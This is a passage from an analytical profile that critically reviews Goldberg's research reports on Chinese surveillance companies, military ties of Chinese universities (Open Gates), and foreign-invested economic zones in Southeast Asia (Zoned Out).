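- Luokung makes mapping systems. A manager at one of its subsidiaries said that the system it designed for the city of Nanjing processed more than 300 million vehicle positions a day, and that police could replay a suspicious vehicle's movements. This is good evidence of what the system can do, since it comes from the company.
- Taoping supplied police command centres, where officers watch and analyse camera footage, to cities including Beijing, Shenzhen and Foshan. A former subsidiary also tried to patent a model that would assess "social stability" partly from how often people petitioned the government. The patent office refused the application, and the article has no evidence that police used the model.
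- Datasea develops audio surveillance. Its possible link to Xinjiang is indirect: it had an agreement with an investment group that had a separate agreement with a paramilitary organisation there, which is under American sanctions. Case-Levine and Goldberg acknowledged that they had not confirmed where Datasea's audio products were in use.

They nevertheless wrote that police used all three companies' technology to "stifle political dissent". For Luokung and Taoping, that is a reasonable inference from how Chinese police generally work, but the article does not trace a particular arrest to any of the products. The claim about Datasea is overstated. The section on delisting also gives Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii as examples of Nasdaq-traded companies that Washington had already acted against, but none of them traded on the Nasdaq.

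The case for delisting was partly financial, because all three companies had nearly been delisted before over low share prices or weak finances. Nasdaq had also decided to remove Luokung in 2021, after the Defense Department put it on a list of Chinese military companies, but reversed its decision after a judge suspended the resulting investment ban. In May 2025, a letter from the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025) to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission made a similar complaint about Chinese companies on American exchanges, though there is no sign that it drew on the article.

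### Other articles

*Foreign Policy* published "A Divided Washington Is (Sort of) United on China" on November 9, 2020, and CNAS also posted its opening. Goldberg may have co-written the article, but this is unconfirmed. It is more optimistic than the December article and presents China as one of the few subjects on which a divided Congress might pass significant laws.

According to Hunterbrook Media's author page, Goldberg has also written for the L.A. Review of Books, and The Wire China has a contributor page for him. No article titles have been found for either publication, and no article by him in The National Interest is known.

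## Investigations at C4ADS

C4ADS published two works by Goldberg four days apart in June 2021. He wrote *Zoned Out*, about economic zones in Southeast Asia, with four co-authors, and *Open Gates*, about Chinese universities and the defence industry, alone. Together they cover the main subjects in his C4ADS staff profile.

The CNAS reports relied mostly on published research, whereas C4ADS analysts work from public records. C4ADS described its process in slides for the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of American research universities. Engineers combine translated datasets so that analysts can match names across them. The Chinese data included 1.1 million academic papers. The analysts then screen for connections up to three steps from a target. For example, an arms manufacturer's shareholding in a company counts as one step, and that company's link to its own subsidiary counts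 as a second.

This work can support policies discussed in the CNAS research, such as end-user controls on AI chips. But a link in the records justifies a closer look and doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. Both publications carry a notice that naming a company does not imply it broke the law.

### *Open Gates*

A foreign university that wants to work with a Chinese one has to consider military-civil fusion, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) defines as the Communist Party's policy of maximising links between the military and civilian sectors. Many leading Chinese universities have some military connection, so avoiding all of them would end a lot of harmless research. In *Open Gates*, Goldberg (2021) tried to identify which professors and laboratories within a university had these connections, so that foreign universities could avoid those and keep working with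 the rest.

He looked for companies in which both a university and a defence conglomerate held shares, directly or through subsidiaries. Chinese universities have invested in their professors' businesses since the late 1980s, partly to earn money and partly because the government wants their inventions used. Most of these businesses have nothing to do with weapons, but if an arms manufacturer also holds shares in one, the business probably makes something the manufacturer wants.

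The search had four steps:

1. Goldberg chose 79 mostly civilian universities that ASPI had already linked to the military, and seven state-owned conglomerates.
2. From Chinese corporate records, he identified more than 60,000 companies in which they had invested, including over 20,000 in the universities' networks.
3. He used software from Palantir, an American data company, to find companies that appeared in both sets. It followed ownership for two steps from each conglomerate and three from each university.
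4. Analysts reviewed the matches for relevance to American national security.

The search found dozens of joint ventures, but the number depends heavily on how far it follows the ownership chains. When Goldberg followed them two steps further, 45 of the 79 universities shared an investment with a conglomerate. A longer search finds owners who hide behind shell companies, but it also finds more irrelevant businesses. Even the shorter search included some, such as a car company and a healthcare firm.

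The choice of conglomerates is harder to defend. Later in the brief, Goldberg lists seven companies as the "full roster" of China's most prominent defence conglomerates, but his search left out two of them, the rocket and missile manufacturer CASC and the arms manufacturer CSGC. He searched for the nuclear company CNNC and the airliner manufacturer COMAC instead, without explaining why. The search would therefore have missed any joint venture whose only defence investor was CASC or CSGC.

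#### A gyroscope company

The most detailed example is AVIC Gyro, which makes fibre-optic gyroscopes for guiding and controlling aircraft and spacecraft. According to the corporate registry, the state aerospace group AVIC owned 77 percent of it through two affiliates. The other shareholders were Beihang University's asset management company and Zhang Chunxi, a Beihang engineering professor who was also AVIC Gyro's chief engineer.

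AVIC Gyro's website listed a safety accreditation for military production, and the company's customers included another AVIC subsidiary. University pages showed that Zhang still taught students. He had also written a paper with a professor in Italy and served on conference committees with foreign academics. A foreign colleague could easily have known him only as a professor.

The records are good evidence of who owned the company and of Zhang's two jobs, but they don't show that foreign research helped to build a gyroscope. The paper with the Italian professor was about how solar wind affects the upper atmosphere. The case is also an easy one, since few foreign universities would need corporate records to be wary of Beihang, which specialises in aerospace and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

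#### What the patents show

Goldberg also examined more than 1,000 patents held by twenty joint ventures and found that their partner universities had originally filed nearly 40 percent of them. That average may be misleading because two of the companies he describes, a radar company and a nuclear reactor designer, had 362 university patents between them. If both were among the twenty and the total was close to 1,000, these two held about nine-tenths of the university patents, and only about one in ten of the other companies' patents came from a university.

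| Company | University | Defence shareholder in the brief | Patents | Originally the university's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar research company in Xi'an | Xidian | CETC, a military electronics group | 348 | 200 |
| Chinergy (nuclear reactors) | Tsinghua | CNNC | 238 | 162 |
| Focunergy (lasers) | Huazhong | None | 69 | 57 |
| Huazhong CNC (machine-tool controls) | Huazhong | None | 244 | 121 |

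Goldberg acknowledged that the last two rows are a problem for the method. He looked at Huazhong University of Science and Technology because it shared an investment with a missile manufacturer. But its more important military ties were through companies that had no defence shareholder and sold to the defence conglomerates as ordinary suppliers. One of them, Huazhong CNC, reported that China's ten leading defence conglomerates had chosen it as their bulk supplier in 2017. A search based only on shared ownership would have missed Huazhong CNC, so such a search cannot rule out a university's military ties.

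A patent transfer also does not prove military use. Goldberg wrote that the work of more than 60 Xidian professors was "being used, indirectly, to develop military technology". This is plausible, because the radar company said it was developing products for the military market, but he did not trace any patent to a product. He also claimed that joint ventures shift research towards the needs of the defence industry. His example is a Peking University physicist who took money from CNNC in 2001 because he was short of funds for his work on magnets. The example shows why a professor might want such a partner, but it does not show that CNNC changed the physicist's research.

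In the Tsinghua chapter, Goldberg wrongly described Tongfang, a large technology company, as having started as a joint venture between Tsinghua and CNNC. Tsinghua founded it in 1997, and CNNC agreed to buy the university's 21 percent stake only in 2019. Several of the foreign connections in the chapter are much older, including a Boeing laboratory from 2010 and a Hitachi laboratory that was operating in 2012. Tongfang had a military division before CNNC arrived, so there was still reason for caution. But the foreign partners had not been dealing with a company part-owned by CNNC, so anyone using the method needs to check when each link existed.

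*Open Gates* is more useful as a demonstration than as a reference. It lists the universities and conglomerates but not all the joint ventures. To check a prospective partner, a research office would have to repeat the search, which has become harder. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese data providers were restricting foreign access to corporate records, partly because American think tanks had used such data in reports on China's military.

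The problem has become more prominent. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 set new rules to protect American government-funded research from foreign interference, and the Biden administration expanded them (ISDP, 2026). In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting partnerships with American universities to strengthen its military (*Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties*, 2025). No official use or published criticism of Goldberg's brief is known.

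### *Zoned Out*

An economic development zone is an area a government sets aside to attract business, usually with tax breaks, looser rules or new roads and ports. In *Zoned Out*, Goldberg, Kearns and colleagues (2021) studied such zones in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam. They called a zone foreign-invested if public sources showed that foreign money had gone into developing it. They also included unofficial zones, which had no government designation but were known as business centres and had significant foreign activity.

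They identified 110 zones: 40 in Cambodia, 20 in Myanmar, 19 in Vietnam, 16 in Thailand and 15 in Laos. The list can't be complete, because the definition covers industrial parks and Vietnam alone had more than 300, many of them with foreign investors. The sample probably favours zones that were already well known, so its percentages may not hold for all zones in the region.

The report lists its authors alphabetically and doesn't specify who did what. Ben Spevack already specialised in these zones, Max Kearns was a data scientist, and Sofia Vargas had studied corruption in public works. Goldberg's expertise best fits the chapter on Chinese private security companies, but it is only a guess that he worked on it.

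#### Measuring growth from space

Few zones publish economic figures, so the authors used satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase with economic activity. For each year, they divided the light from a zone by the country's total. If the zone's share rose, it was growing faster than the country. This removes national booms and slumps from the comparison, but a zone that gets brighter can still show "negative growth" if the rest of the country brightens faster.

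The median growth in a zone's share of light was about 1.3 percent in the three years before the zone was established and more than 11 percent in the three years after. But the share grew by less than 1.25 percent in a quarter of the zones after they opened, and it fell in six. The satellite data began in 2012, so only 34 zones, less than a third of the full list, had figures for the earlier period.

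Goldberg and colleagues concluded that zones generally promote development. The figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because they include no comparison with similar places that did not become zones. Governments may choose sites where growth is already likely. Factories may also move into a zone from the next district, which makes the zone brighter without making the country richer. The effect of Chinese-built zones on their host countries was still disputed two years later, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *China’s overseas economic and trade cooperation zones* (2023).

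The authors also found that zones did better in countries with smaller economies, and explained this with the theory that growth slows as countries become richer. This reasoning is weak because they compared only five countries and used each country's total output, whereas the theory is about output per person.

C4ADS got a closer view from the satellite company Planet Labs, which used AI to detect new buildings, and the data broker Venntel, which supplied anonymised phone locations. At Saysettha, a zone near the capital of Laos, phones clustered on an empty plot in July 2019, and by October a large building stood there. C4ADS counts anything free or for sale as "publicly available", so the phone data qualified, although few of the phones' owners probably expected this use. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Venntel and its parent company of selling sensitive location data unlawfully.

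#### Crime, pollution and foreign influence

Satellite images can make a zone look successful while missing the most important facts about it. At MDS Thmorda in Cambodia, the area covered by buildings grew by more than 350 percent between 2018 and 2020, but a Cambodian human rights group reported that the developers had forced residents out and destroyed homes. The United States had also imposed sanctions on the owner's companies over illegal logging.

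The authors searched news, court and NGO reports in the local languages for allegations of environmental damage or conflict with local people. They found at least one for 60 percent of the 110 zones, but did not test each allegation. The true figure could be higher, since pollution in a remote part of Laos may go unreported, or lower, since some of the reports may be wrong.

The evidence on other crimes is thinner. Corruption was common in all five countries, and the authors could not show that zones made it worse. They had records of 126 drug seizures in provinces that contained a zone, but a seizure in the same province is weak evidence about the zone itself. They acknowledged that zones were only loosely correlated with trafficking, apart from a few notorious places such as the Golden Triangle zone in Laos.

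Their account of Sihanoukville, on the Cambodian coast, also does not clearly separate a zone from its surroundings. The Chinese-run zone is a factory estate with more than 20,000 workers, but the casinos, soaring rents and rubbish that take up much of the chapter were mostly in the nearby city. The city's problems are poor evidence of what the zone did, although there were also serious complaints about the factories, including compulsory overtime and locked doors.

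To assess foreign influence, the authors looked at who owned each zone, what rights the contract gave the owners, and whether the site had military value. Among the zones with data, the average foreign stake ranged from 12 percent in Thailand to 73 percent in Laos. But a breakdown of foreign and domestic investors was available for only a fifth of Cambodian zones and two Vietnamese ones.

Chinese nationals ran 29 of the 49 foreign private security companies registered in Cambodia and Myanmar, the only two of the five countries whose registries gave owners' nationalities. The count covers all of both countries, not just their zones, and doesn't show who was working for Beijing. The owners included former police officers and soldiers, but organised crime figures had also entered the business. Wan Kuok Koi, a former triad leader from Macau, said his security company would serve China's Belt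 and Road investment programme. China's foreign ministry denied an American claim that he belonged to a state advisory body.

Shwe Kokko, an unofficial zone on Myanmar's border with Thailand, shows more clearly how misleading a public claim can be. Its developer, Yatai International, advertised a $15 billion city as part of the Belt and Road programme. Myanmar's government had approved only a luxury housing estate, and in August 2020 the Chinese embassy said the project had nothing to do with the programme. Goldberg and colleagues blamed vague laws and the local militia's power for the illegal casinos and land seizures that followed. Shwe Kokko later became a major centre for online fraud, and in September 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Yatai and its founder, She Zhijiang.

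The main recommendations were to publish zone contracts and ownership in open databases, monitor zones automatically and set up joint task forces to deal with the harm the zones cause. No government is known to have acted on these recommendations.

### Later work

No later C4ADS publication under Goldberg's name is known, including from 2025 and 2026, although he became a senior analyst there. C4ADS may have shared some of his work privately with partners or published it without his name. His Hunterbrook Media author page mentions coverage of his work by CNN and the South China Morning Post but does not identify the stories.
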